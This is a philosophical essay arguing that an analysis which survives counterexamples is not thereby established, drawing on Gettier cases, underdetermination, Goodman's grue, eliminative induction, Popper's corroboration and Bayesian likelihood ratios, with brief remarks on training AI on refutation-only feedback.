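# Why surviving counterexamples does not establish a philosophical analysis

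## Analyses, counterexamples and the argument in outline

In philosophy, an analysis is a statement of necessary and sufficient conditions for a concept, or for the thing the concept picks out, and its purpose is to say what that thing is. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it. Conditions are jointly sufficient if everything that meets all of them falls under the concept. For example, being a plane figure with four equal sides and four right angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square. Philosophers have looked for comparable conditions for knowledge, causation, meaning and justice, mostly without success.

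Philosophers usually test an analysis by looking for a counterexample, an actual or imagined case that the analysis includes but should exclude, or excludes but should include. Socrates was already using this test when he asked whether justice, if it consists in paying one's debts, requires returning a borrowed weapon to an owner who has gone mad. Showing that an analysis gets a case wrong requires a verdict, a judgement on whether the concept applies there. If the verdict is correct, a single counterexample is enough to show that the analysis is false as stated. But an analysis may have met no counterexamples either because it is right or because nobody has yet thought of a case it gets wrong, and the people testing it cannot tell which from the lack of counterexamples alone.

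### Knowledge as justified true belief

The best-known example is the analysis of knowing that something is the case, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a proposed analysis the form "S knows that P if and only if J", where S is a person, P is a proposition and J is the list of conditions.

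The list has to fit every possible case, not only the actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates why. George Washington is the first President of the United States, and no actual case contradicts this, but someone else could have been first, so being the first President is not what it is to be George Washington. An invented story can therefore refute an analysis just as well as a real event can.

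Even fitting every possible case is probably not enough to establish an analysis. Someone knows that it is raining if and only if two plus two is four and they know that it is raining. No possible case refutes that claim, but it is useless as an account of knowledge.

Most of the twentieth-century literature on knowledge starts from an analysis with three conditions. S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The analysis requires truth because nobody can know a falsehood. Eighty-four is not prime, so nobody knows that it is. It requires belief because a person who has not accepted something does not seem to know it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If William is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know that it would land tails.

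In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if a person is justified in believing one thing, deduces another from it and accepts the conclusion, then that person is justified in believing the conclusion too.

In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The deduction is valid, and Smith accepts its conclusion.

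In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know he has them. The conclusion is therefore true, Smith believes it, and he is justified in believing it because he deduced it from something he had strong evidence for. All the conditions are met, yet Smith does not know the conclusion, because he based his belief on a count of the coins in the wrong man's pocket and it is true by accident.

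Anyone who rejects either assumption can deny that the case is a counterexample, and a minority of epistemologists do hold that a justified belief must be true. Nearly everyone else accepts that the analysis fails.

The history of the justified true belief analysis is messier than the tidy story in which it survived from Plato until Gettier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the story of a widely accepted "traditional" analysis something of a convenient fiction, since the analysis was stated mostly by its attackers. Cases like Gettier's are also old. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and finds water there under a rock. That example was nearly twelve centuries old when A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm published close relatives of the three-part analysis in the 1950s. Whether an analysis appears to have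 no counterexamples depends partly on which cases the philosophers assessing it have read or thought of.

### Too broad, too narrow

Gettier's case shows that an analysis is too broad, because it counts something as knowledge that is not. An analysis can also be too narrow and exclude something it should include. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that the belief condition makes the analysis of knowledge too narrow. His character Albert, quizzed on English history, thinks he is guessing when he answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. But he also gets most of the other questions right, which suggests that he once learned these facts and still remembers them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Other philosophers reply that Albert does believe it, tacitly, or that he is too unsure to know it.

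The definition "a game is an activity done for fun" is a less contested example of narrowness. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested it on a stressed professional poker player who gets no enjoyment from playing. Poker is still a game, so the definition excludes something it should include.

When an analysis is too broad, its defender usually adds a condition. The natural addition after Gettier was that S must not have inferred the belief from anything false. Smith inferred his from the falsehood that Jones would get the job, so the new condition excludes his case. When an analysis is too narrow, its defender usually loosens a condition or adds an alternative. One might say that a game is an activity done for fun, or one in which people compete under agreed rules. This definition includes poker again, but it also includes elections, so it is now too broad.

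Bishop (1992), in *The Possibility of Conceptual Clarity in Philosophy*, called this routine "counterexample philosophy". Someone proposes conditions, others look for counterexamples, and the proposer responds to any they find by amending the account, giving it up, or keeping it anyway. Philosophers amended the analysis of knowledge for decades, and no version has won general acceptance.

### Survivors and the refutational signal

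In this report, a survivor is an analysis that agrees with every verdict anyone has tested it against so far. Being a survivor is weaker than having no counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions distinguishes having no actual counterexamples from having no possible ones, and both from giving a term the right sense. A survivor may lack all of these merits, because there may be counterexamples among the cases nobody has examined.

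Two analyses that survive the known counterexamples can also contradict each other. Suppose the only cases anyone has considered are the two in Gettier's paper. In the other case, Smith validly infers "Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona" from good but misleading evidence about the Ford, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Justified true belief with the added clause about false inferences handles both cases. So does the quite different proposal that knowledge is true belief caused by the fact believed, because Smith's own coins did not cause his belief about the coins, and Brown's being in Barcelona did not cause Smith's belief about Brown.

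Suppose James looks across a park at a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by sight, and concludes that there is a dog in the field. There is a real dog there, hidden from him a few feet from the robot. James seems to have formed his belief just by looking, without inferring it from a falsehood, so on the first proposal he knows that there is a dog in the field. On the second he does not, because the real dog had no part in causing his belief. At most one of these proposals is correct, but Gettier's two cases alone would have given no reason to prefer either.

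A refutational signal is feedback that indicates only whether a thesis has been refuted. An examiner who crosses out wrong answers and writes nothing else gives this kind of feedback. A refutation-trained system is one whose only reward comes through such a signal. It might earn the reward by refuting other people's theses or by proposing theses that stay unrefuted. The system could be a person building a career, a philosophical school with its own habits of praise, or an AI model in training.

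The AI case is realistic. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith points out that aligning AI successfully may require a good deal of conceptual research, meaning research that empirical feedback and formal methods cannot easily evaluate. Counterexamples seem to be the closest thing philosophy has to checkable results, so training AI on them is tempting.

A search for counterexamples cannot establish that a definition is correct in the way a verifier can for a formal proof. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a training set-up for code and formal proofs in which a verifier gives each attempt a reward of one if it is correct and zero if it is not. For proofs, the verifier is the compiler of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so any proof that earns a one is correct. If a definition earned a one for being unrefuted, we would know only that a search had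 found no counterexample, and the search may have been a poor one.

Training does not have to rely on so thin a signal. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports fine-tuning a model to evaluate critiques in philosophy and similar fields, with the aim of building reward models, whose scores serve as the reward in training. Such a judge could in principle credit a thesis for more than going unrefuted. Drucker and Mahowald's experiment is closer in form to training on survival alone. One instance of a language model attacked a definition with a counterexample, another repaired it, and the cycle repeated, but the models received no reward and did not learn from the exchange.

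### The argument

The case against treating survival as proof runs as follows.

1. A refutational signal reports only whether a definition missorts a case that someone has examined.
2. Many incompatible definitions missort none of the examined cases.
3. So the signal ranks all of these definitions equally.
4. Choosing among them needs grounds of another kind.
5. So survival alone does not establish any of them.

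The argument assumes that the verdicts on cases are correct, which some philosophers dispute. In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) suggests that the justified-true-belief analysis might be true despite Gettier's counterexamples. In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) warns of "fool's counterexamples" that mislead nearly everyone.

A shopping bill has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The total rules out six oranges, but it leaves open whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, where the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. The bill is still useful because it rules out many combinations.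 Likewise, surviving counterexamples may be worth something, and the argument concludes only that it doesn't settle whether an analysis is correct.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 2 is about how many rivals there are, and the two accounts of James and the dog are only one pair. One could resist premise 2 by denying that the supposed rivals are distinct. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, call this the "identical rivals" response. It holds that what look like two theories may be two formulations of one. This is surely right in some cases, since "unmarried man" and "man without a spouse" are not competing accounts of a bachelor. But the response does not apply to definitions that classify some possible case differently, which are the ones premise 2 concerns.

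Most critics would challenge step 3. The philosopher of science Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, grants that indefinitely many contrary theories entail any finite body of evidence. He thinks this is trivial, but denies that it makes the theories equally worthy of belief. "Reject theories that have known falsifying instances" is only one rule for choosing between theories, and if it does not settle the choice, other rules may. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, similarly objects that the general thesis of underdetermination rests on an impoverished account of induction. On views like these, the same set of verdicts might support one surviving analysis much better than another.

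Step 3 withstands this objection because it is about how the signal ranks the definitions, not how well the verdicts support each one. A signal that carries only "refuted" or "not refuted" ranks all survivors equally, however unequal their support. Laudan therefore supports the argument more than he opposes it, because his further rules are the grounds that premise 4 requires. Weatherson lists such grounds for philosophy. Besides doing reasonably well on cases, he says, a good analysis should avoid unacceptable theoretical consequences, pick out something theoretically significant in theoretically significant terms, and be simple. These standards need their own defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination makes the parallel point against Laudan on behalf of W. V. O. Quine, who held that even our rules for revising beliefs are open to revision.

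The harder objection is to the words "of another kind" in premise 4. Suppose two surviving definitions have identical scores on twenty strange cases. One already implied all twenty verdicts before anyone had looked at the cases. The other was built up clause by clause, with each clause added to handle a case that had just refuted the previous version. Most people would trust the first more, and a critic can say that this preference comes only from the history of attempted refutations. The defender can answer that a refutational signal, as defined, excludes that history and includes only the fact that neither definition now stands refuted. That answer saves the premise, but it makes what "survival alone" can show depend on how much of the testing one counts as part of survival. Someone who kept the whole record would have more evidence than someone who kept only the score.

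## How many definitions fit the same cases

Two definitions of knowledge that agree on both of Gettier's cases disagree about the case of James and the robot dog. Premise 2 requires many such rivals, and we can see how many there can be by counting them in a small toy problem.

### Sixteen kinds of case

Suppose that whether someone knows a proposition depends on just four yes-or-no features: whether it is true, whether she believes it, whether she has a good justification for believing it, and whether somebody told her. We can write each case as four digits in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a station clerk correctly tells Ana that the last train has gone, and she believes him with good reason, her case is 1111. If she watches the train leave instead, her case is 1110, because nobody told her.

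Four features with two values each give 2^4 = 16 kinds of case. A definition of knowledge either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 definitions that differ in what they include. Definitions that differ only in wording count as one.

Exactly half of the definitions include any given kind of case. A verdict on one kind therefore refutes half of them, a verdict on a second kind refutes half of the remainder, and so on. The table gives five verdicts that most people would accept. Its last column is for a shorter list of 81 definitions, explained below.

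| Ana's situation | Kind | Does she know? | Survivors out of 65,536 | Survivors out of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk tells her, correctly, and she believes him | 1111 | Yes | 32,768 | 16 |
| She watches the train leave | 1110 | Yes | 16,384 | 8 |
| The clerk, usually reliable, is wrong this time | 0111 | No | 8,192 | 4 |
| The clerk is right but she can't bring herself to believe him | 1011 | No | 4,096 | 2 |
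| A fortune-teller tells her, she believes it, and it happens to be true | 1101 | No | 2,048 | 1 |

After five verdicts, 2,048 definitions survive. For each of the eleven kinds of case still without a verdict, 1,024 of these definitions include the case and 1,024 exclude it, so together they provide no basis for predicting the next verdict. More verdicts don't change this. After fifteen, two definitions remain, and one includes the last kind of case while the other excludes it.

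Justified true belief is one of the 2,048 definitions. Another is "true belief that is either justified or did not come from someone else". If Ana has a baseless hunch that the last train has gone, and it has (1100), she knows it has gone on the second definition but not on the first. The second definition is implausible, but it fits all five cases.

With m features and verdicts on n kinds of case, the number of surviving definitions is 2 to the power (2^m − n). A fifth feature raises the number before any verdicts from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion, and a sixth raises it to about 18 billion billion. *Limitations*, a section of a machine-learning textbook, uses the same arithmetic to explain why no program can learn from data alone. It also states the "no-free-lunch theorem", which compares any two rules for predicting the unseen cases, even if one is the worst available. Among all the functions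 that fit the data, the first rule predicts better on as many as the second does. If all those functions were equally likely to be the truth, careful prediction would do no better than guessing. According to the textbook, people and programs can learn because the functions are not equally likely. A learner needs some preference among them that does not come from the data.

### What a restriction does

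No philosopher considers all 65,536 definitions. Most look for a list of conditions that must all hold, as in "true, believed and justified". If each definition can only require, forbid or ignore each of the four features, there are 3^4 = 81 definitions. "True belief", for example, requires truth and belief and ignores the other two features.

The same five verdicts now leave exactly one definition, justified true belief. Since 1111 is a case of knowledge, the correct definition cannot require the absence of any feature, which leaves 16 definitions. Since 1110 is also a case of knowledge, the definition cannot require that somebody told her, which leaves 8. The case of the mistaken clerk has every remaining feature except truth, so the definition must require truth to exclude it. In the same way, it must require belief to exclude the case of Ana's disbelief, and justification to exclude the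 case of the fortune-teller.

The same five verdicts left 2,048 definitions in one exercise and only one in the other, entirely because the second exercise considered just 81 definitions to begin with. That restriction ruled out 65,455 definitions before anyone had looked at a case, about as many as nine or ten further verdicts would have. A companion section of the textbook, *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, has a nearly identical example, in which a program predicts which articles a user will read. The program has been given examples of five of the 16 possible combinations of features, and it can make predictions about others only because its designers restricted the rules it may consider. The textbook calls this a "restriction bias".

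This restriction does no harm if the right definition fits it, but it excludes every definition that needs an "or", such as the repaired definition of a game. If the right definition of a concept needs an "or", working through the 81 definitions will either rule them all out or leave only false ones.

Gettier's paper exposes a worse problem. Smith's belief about the coins is true and justified, and he deduced it rather than being told it. His case is therefore 1110, the same kind as Ana's when she watches the train leave. Each of the 65,536 definitions treats Smith and Ana alike, so if Ana knows and Smith doesn't, all of them are wrong, including the one that beat the other 80. The five verdicts in the table were correct about Ana, and the reasoning from them was valid, but the list of features left out whatever distinguishes her case from Smith's.

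Adding a feature for whether the person inferred the belief from a falsehood separates Smith from Ana, but it raises the number of possible definitions to 4.3 billion. James inferred nothing from a falsehood, so he still has the same combination of features as Ana on the platform. Anyone who thinks James doesn't know there is a dog in the field needs a sixth feature.

### Counting cases of causation

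Whoever invents a toy problem chooses its features, so this one might look rigged. In 2010 Clark Glymour and eight co-authors did a similar count for a real philosophical dispute, over "actual causation". The dispute is about when one particular event causes another, as when a lightning strike causes a forest fire. Hundreds of papers in philosophy, law, economics, physics and computer science propose or criticise definitions of this relation.

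A natural first definition of causation is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Her throw caused the breakage, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the definition wrongly excludes her throw as a cause. Philosophers then amend the definition, and someone thinks of a new counterexample.

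To find out how many such arrangements there are, Glymour and his co-authors counted causal models. A causal model lists events that may or may not happen, specifies which of them depend directly on which others, and gives a rule for each dependence. With three potential causes and one effect, they found 190,517 possible models, which a natural restriction reduced to 50,745. With five potential causes, there are more than 4 billion. Five potential causes can combine in 32 ways, and a rule for the effect must specify whether it happens in each, so there are 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion, even without counting the ways the causes might depend on one another.

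The literature they were criticising discussed about a dozen examples, which is one for every 16,000 of the three-cause models, or one for about every 4,200 after the restriction. Even if each model calls for only one verdict, there are 2^190,505 definitions that agree on a dozen verdicts and differ somewhere else among the 190,517 models. That number has more than 57,000 digits.

Nearly all of those definitions are absurd, and a defender of the usual method can fairly object that nobody needs to examine all 190,517 models, since many of them will raise the same issue as the bottle. A dozen examples might be enough if they represented every issue. Glymour and his co-authors deny that they do, because cases with more causes produce puzzles that the small cases do not contain. They also see no reason to treat philosophers' judgements about such cases as authoritative. They argue that proposing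 definitions and testing them on a handful of stories will not find a correct definition of actual causation, but they do not conclude that none exists.

Restricting the models to 50,745 reduces the number of cases that a definition has to get right, whereas the number of candidates is reduced by considering only 81 definitions. Even with only 50,745 models, the number of candidates that fit a dozen verdicts has more than 15,000 digits. A definition of causation that beats its rivals must therefore owe most of its advantage to limits on what anyone was willing to propose.

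### Grue, and rivals made to order

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to think that even patient testing would not eliminate every rival definition. He called it the new riddle of induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the riddle is that our evidence could equally well support generalisations quite different from the ones we draw from it.

Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first claim implies that emeralds first dug up after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. The second claim doesn't require any emerald to change colour, because those dug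 up after t would have been blue all along.

The same method works on any analysis. Suppose we reverse a surviving definition's answer on a kind of case nobody has judged and keep its other answers. The new definition contradicts the old one but also survives, because it agrees with every verdict so far. For example, "knowledge is justified true belief, except on the Martian moon Phobos, where true belief is enough" fits every case in the literature exactly as well as justified true belief does, provided none of those cases is set on Phobos. If k kinds of case remain unexamined, reversing the answers in every possible combination yields 2^k − 1 rivals. Ana's eleven unsettled kinds give 2,047 rivals, which together with the original make the 2,048 survivors counted earlier.

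Some features also come in degrees, such as the strength of a person's evidence, and then infinitely many rival definitions fit any finite number of verdicts. The encyclopedia compares this to drawing curves through points on a graph, where infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. It adds that little follows directly for science, where theorists seldom just fit curves to points.

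Most philosophers would say that the Phobos definition isn't a serious rival. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, makes this point about conspiracy theories. A sufficiently elaborate story about a faked moon landing is compatible with the photographs and the rock samples, but that doesn't make it a serious rival to the ordinary account. She is right, and the Phobos definition isn't worth pursuing either. But it has the same record against counterexamples as the definition it copies, so something other than that record must make it worse.

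The obvious reason to reject a rival definition that fits the same cases is that it contains an arbitrary exception, but Goodman's example shows that arbitrariness is hard to pin down. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so green would look like the gerrymandered colour to them. The textbook section *Limitations* builds a similar example without mentioning time. One vocabulary has the words x, y and z, and another has a, b and c. "An odd number of x, y and z hold" is a clumsy condition in the first vocabulary, but in the second it is simply a. Likewise, "an odd number of a, b and c hold" is clumsy in the second vocabulary, but in the first it is simply y. *Limitations* treats this as a minor worry, because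 languages evolved to be useful and so a preference for what is simple in our own language need not be suspect. That may well be correct. If so, we have a reason to prefer one surviving definition to another, but our verdicts on cases did not provide it.

Nor does premise 2 depend on silly rivals. Sensible people have defended both the clause about false inferences and the causal account of knowledge.

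### Refuting all but one

The main objection to this argument is that the arithmetic, though correct, doesn't matter, because in practice philosophers choose among a few serious candidates. On this view, if counterexamples refute all but one of these, the remaining one is correct, and its survival has established an analysis.

Philosophers of science call this eliminative induction, or eliminative inference. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* describes it as a disjunctive syllogism, an argument of the form "A or B, not A, therefore B". It starts from a supposedly exhaustive list of hypotheses. Evidence rules out all but one, so the remaining one must be true. This form of argument is valid, and detectives and doctors often use it.

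The weak point is the word "exhaustive", because counterexamples can rule out the other items on a list without showing that the list contains the truth. In *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher of science van Fraassen made this objection to inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. He argued that people can compare only the hypotheses somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Anyone who thinks the winner is more likely true than false must already think the truth is more likely than not to be on the list. The 81 definitions had this problem, since justified true belief was the best of them and Gettier's case suggests that none of them was correct.

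Eliminating definitions can even lower the probability that the correct one is on the list. Suppose an epistemologist gives a 50 per cent chance that the correct definition is among the 81 on the list and a 50 per cent chance that it is among the other 65,455, and treats the definitions within each group as equally likely. The sole survivor on the list started with a probability of 0.5/81, or about 0.0062. The 2,047 definitions off the list that also survive the five verdicts started with a combined probability of 0.5 × 2,047/65,455, or about 0.0156. After the refuted definitions are removed, the probability that the listed survivor is correct is 0.0062/(0.0062 + 0.0156), or about 28 per cent. The epistemologist should now be less confident that the list contains the correct definition, because the verdicts refuted a larger proportion of the definitions on the list, 80 of 81, than off it.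 If the epistemologist had started with 90 per cent confidence in the list, the survivor would end at 78 per cent.

These figures assume that all the unlisted definitions are equally likely. Someone who gives Phobos-like definitions almost no weight will get a much better result for the surviving definition, but that weighting again comes from the person rather than from the cases.

One reply van Fraassen considers is that human beings have a natural talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answers that evolution selected our ancestors for traits that had worked in the past, which gives no assurance about new theories. The reply is more plausible in philosophy than in physics, since the concept of knowledge is ours in a way that the electron is not, and people who can use a concept might be expected to find its definition. But people follow rules of grammar that they could not state.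 Recognizing that Smith doesn't know is a different skill from explaining why, and decades of amended definitions suggest that philosophers are much better at the first.

Another reply is that we have to choose some definition, but that doesn't give us a reason to believe the one we choose. Van Fraassen borrows an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend a night in the open that will almost certainly kill her. She jumps, but this doesn't show that she expects to reach the other side. Similarly, someone who needs a definition of knowledge for other work can adopt the one that has survived the counterexamples without believing it.

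Van Fraassen also offers a stronger argument, that our best theory is probably false. He reasons that many unformulated theories would explain the evidence at least as well, that most of them must be false, and that we know nothing that marks ours out from the rest. He says he thinks he knows what is wrong with this argument, but maintains that defenders of inference to the best explanation cannot answer it on their own terms. The case against treating survival as proof does not depend on this argument. Being one of 2,048 survivors makes a definition improbable only if all 2,048 deserve equal weight.

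*There Are No Bad Lots* (Davey 2024) gives the most direct recent answer to van Fraassen. It argues that his objection defeats only badly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation. On Davey's version, nobody may draw the inference until they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so it comes fairly late in an inquiry. This seems a sensible rule, but it makes the inference depend largely on those beliefs, and a run of failed counterexamples does not produce them.

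### Alternatives nobody had thought of

The worry about bad lots matters only if thinkers do not usually manage to list the serious candidates. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that in fundamental science they usually have not. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) summarises his argument that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of reasonable alternatives to the theories they accepted, as later theories showed, and that scientists today are probably in the same position. Newton is the usual example. General relativity can explain all the data that Newton had, but nobody conceived of it until the early twentieth century. Someone who carefully eliminated every rival known in 1700 would still have been left with Newton's theory.

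General relativity, unlike grue, was a rival that physicists went on to accept, so the complaint that made-up alternatives are not serious does not undermine Stanford's argument. The argument assumes that today's scientists resemble their predecessors, but a critic can reply that there are now far more scientists, with better ways to search for alternatives.

The analysis of knowledge has a similar history. Alvin Goldman published the causal account in 1967, four years after Gettier's paper. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. Both ideas give the expected answers in most everyday cases, so they would have been good candidates in 1950. But a philosopher who set out that year to eliminate all the rivals to justified true belief would probably not have listed either.

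### When a list is complete

Some lists of possibilities are complete. The shopper with ten dollars' worth of apples and oranges has only six possible baskets, containing from zero to five oranges. If the basket held two apples, the other five possibilities are ruled out, and it held four oranges. Arithmetic fixes this list, provided the shopper bought nothing else and no half fruits. Likewise, suppose a club admits members by a secret rule, and the secretary reveals that the rule is a checklist that requires, forbids or ignores each of four features. Then only 81 definitions are possible, and five well-chosen applicants could establish the rule beyond doubt. Without the secretary's remark, no number of applicants could show that the rule was one of those 81.

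The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same distinction more than a century ago, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. When two theorems of geometry contradict each other, there is no third possibility, so refuting one proves the other. But refuting the hypothesis that light is a stream of particles does not prove that it is a wave in some medium, since both could be false. Duhem asked whether light was "forbidden to be anything else at all".

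Philosophers can always make a list of possibilities complete by pairing a claim with its denial, such as "knowledge is justified true belief" and "knowledge is not justified true belief". But a counterexample to the first claim then proves only the second, which gives no account of what knowledge is.

Some epistemologists reject the assumption that knowledge has an analysis at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on the subject. A complete list of answers must therefore include "no analysis is correct". Counterexamples cannot rule out that answer, because each one refutes a particular analysis. Even if only one analysis remained alongside it, no further case could decide in favour of the analysis.

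Many philosophers doubt that knowledge can be analysed. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 professional philosophers to take part, and 1,785 completed it. About 1,025 answered the question on the analysis of knowledge. Of these, 23.6 per cent accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, 32.2 per cent some other analysis, and 30.6 per cent no analysis, while 13.9 per cent gave some other response. (Respondents could endorse more than one answer.) No answer had the support of a third of them, 57 years after Gettier's paper. The figure for justified true belief is higher than the specialist literature would suggest. Some of those respondents may deny that Gettier's cases are counterexamples, and others may have meant justified true belief plus any further condition that is needed. On causation, 20.5 per cent of those who answered chose "primitive", the view that causation cannot be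 analysed in terms of anything more basic.

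## When surviving tests counts as evidence

An analysis that has withstood forty years of attack by clever opponents seems better supported than one proposed yesterday, even if neither has a known counterexample. A defender of the usual method can therefore give up the claim that survival proves an analysis correct and reasonably say that it is evidence, sometimes strong evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on what the analysis survived and how its author arrived at it.

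### Corroboration

Karl Popper, the best-known advocate of refutation in the philosophy of science, thought that some theories gain no support from having escaped refutation. In his lecture *Science* (1957), he recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience of a thousand such cases. Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to the thousand.

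Popper complained that Adler could have explained any behaviour. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child needs to prove to himself that he dares to attempt a rescue. No behaviour could have counted against the theory, so even a thousand cases that fitted it gave it no support.

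Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place. Nobody would have expected this without the theory, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown no such shift. Popper concluded that a favourable result counts as evidence only when it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. He called such results corroborating evidence, and a theory that passes such tests is corroborated.

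Popper denied that corroboration makes a theory probable. One reason was David Hume's argument that no number of observed cases entitles us to a conclusion about unobserved ones. Popper thought this argument applied to probable conclusions as well as certain ones. He also appealed to content, meaning how much a theory rules out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he held that content and probability vary inversely. For example, "it will rain tomorrow afternoon" rules out more than "it will rain tomorrow", and is less likely to be true. Scientists want theories with a great deal of content, so Popper concluded that they cannot be aiming at high probability. He still thought it rational to accept a well-tested theory tentatively and to act on it.

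Popper's argument from content shows only that the bolder of two theories starts out less probable. He needed it to show that passing a test doesn't make a theory more probable. But evidence can do that, just as black clouds at noon make a forecast of rain that afternoon much more probable. Hume's argument is harder to answer, but it applies to every inference from the observed to the unobserved. Anyone who accepts it in full must deny that there is any support for surviving analyses or for the expectation that the sun will rise.

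### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, kept Popper's demand for serious attempts at refutation and tried to say exactly what makes an attempt serious. On her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the hypothesis been false. Unlike Popper, she treats a pass as positive evidence that the particular error the test could detect is absent. (The ancient sceptic Carneades had likewise given more credit to impressions that stood up to checking.)

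A woman who reads the time from a working clock knows the time. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief gives this answer, but so do "true belief" and almost every other definition anyone has suggested, so the case is hardly a severe test. Bertrand Russell described a harder case, in which someone looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. A definition that ignores luck will probably get that case wrong, as justified true belief does.

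The severity of a test depends on the search for counterexamples as well as on the cases. A definition may have no known counterexamples even though rivals spent decades looking for one, or because hardly anyone has looked. Even an honest search can miss a rare error. If a definition is wrong about one case in a thousand, ten cases drawn at random will all miss the error about 99 per cent of the time (0.999^10 ≈ 0.99). Constructed cases like Gettier's can be much more likely to expose the error than random cases from daily life, provided their inventor has some idea where it might lie.

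### How much survival is worth

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio:

P(survives given true) / P(survives given false)

When an analysis passes its tests, we can use Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to update the odds that it is correct. We multiply those odds by the probability that the analysis would pass if it were correct, divided by the probability that it would pass if it were not.

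Suppose an analysis starts with a 1 per cent chance of being correct (odds of 1 to 99) and undergoes ten independent tests that a correct analysis always passes.

| Chance that a false analysis passes each test | Chance that it passes all ten | Likelihood ratio | The 1 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 91 per cent |
| 0.9 | 35 per cent | about 2.9 | 2.8 per cent |
| 1, because its author patched it to fit these cases | Certain | 1 | 1 per cent |

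In the top row, passing all ten tests is strong evidence for the analysis. Each test is only moderately hard, but a false analysis would fail at least one of them more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The tests in the middle row are easier, so it would take 66 passes to provide equally strong evidence. In the bottom row, the ten passes provide no evidence, because the author would have kept adding clauses until the analysis passed.

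The cases philosophers use as tests are seldom independent. If someone invents one story about a lucky belief and then writes nine variations on it, an analysis that handles the original will probably handle the rest. If passing the original guaranteed passing the others, the ten tests together would provide no more evidence than the original alone, and the ratio in the top row would drop from 1,024 to 2.

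The figures in the left-hand column are also guesses, because "false" covers every way an analysis could be wrong, including errors that almost no case would expose. Mayo avoids assigning probabilities to hypotheses. The starting figure of 1 per cent illustrates a reason to avoid them, since nobody knows how to find the correct value for an analysis of knowledge.

When an analysis passes a test, every rival that was also certain to pass becomes more probable by the same factor. In the toy problem about Ana and the last train, five verdicts reduced 65,536 definitions to 2,048. If all the definitions started equally probable, each survivor is now 32 times as probable as before, but its probability is still only one in 2,048. The increase comes from the definitions that failed, and justified true belief is still no more probable than the definition that makes an exception for Phobos. Testing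 can therefore make an analysis far more credible than it was without giving any reason to prefer it to another survivor.

### New cases and old ones

The likelihood ratio explains why most people trust a definition more if it implied twenty verdicts in advance than if its author patched it to match them. If a false definition had an even chance of matching each verdict, and the cases were independent, twenty correct predictions would multiply the odds that the definition is true by about a million. Twenty matches produced by patching leave the odds unchanged, because the author would have made the definition fit whether or not it was true.

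Philosophers of science call this the difference between prediction and accommodation. Popper's version was a rule that theorists must state beforehand which results would refute their theory. He accepted that an admirer can always save a refuted theory by adding an assumption for the purpose, but thought doing so lowers the theory's scientific standing.

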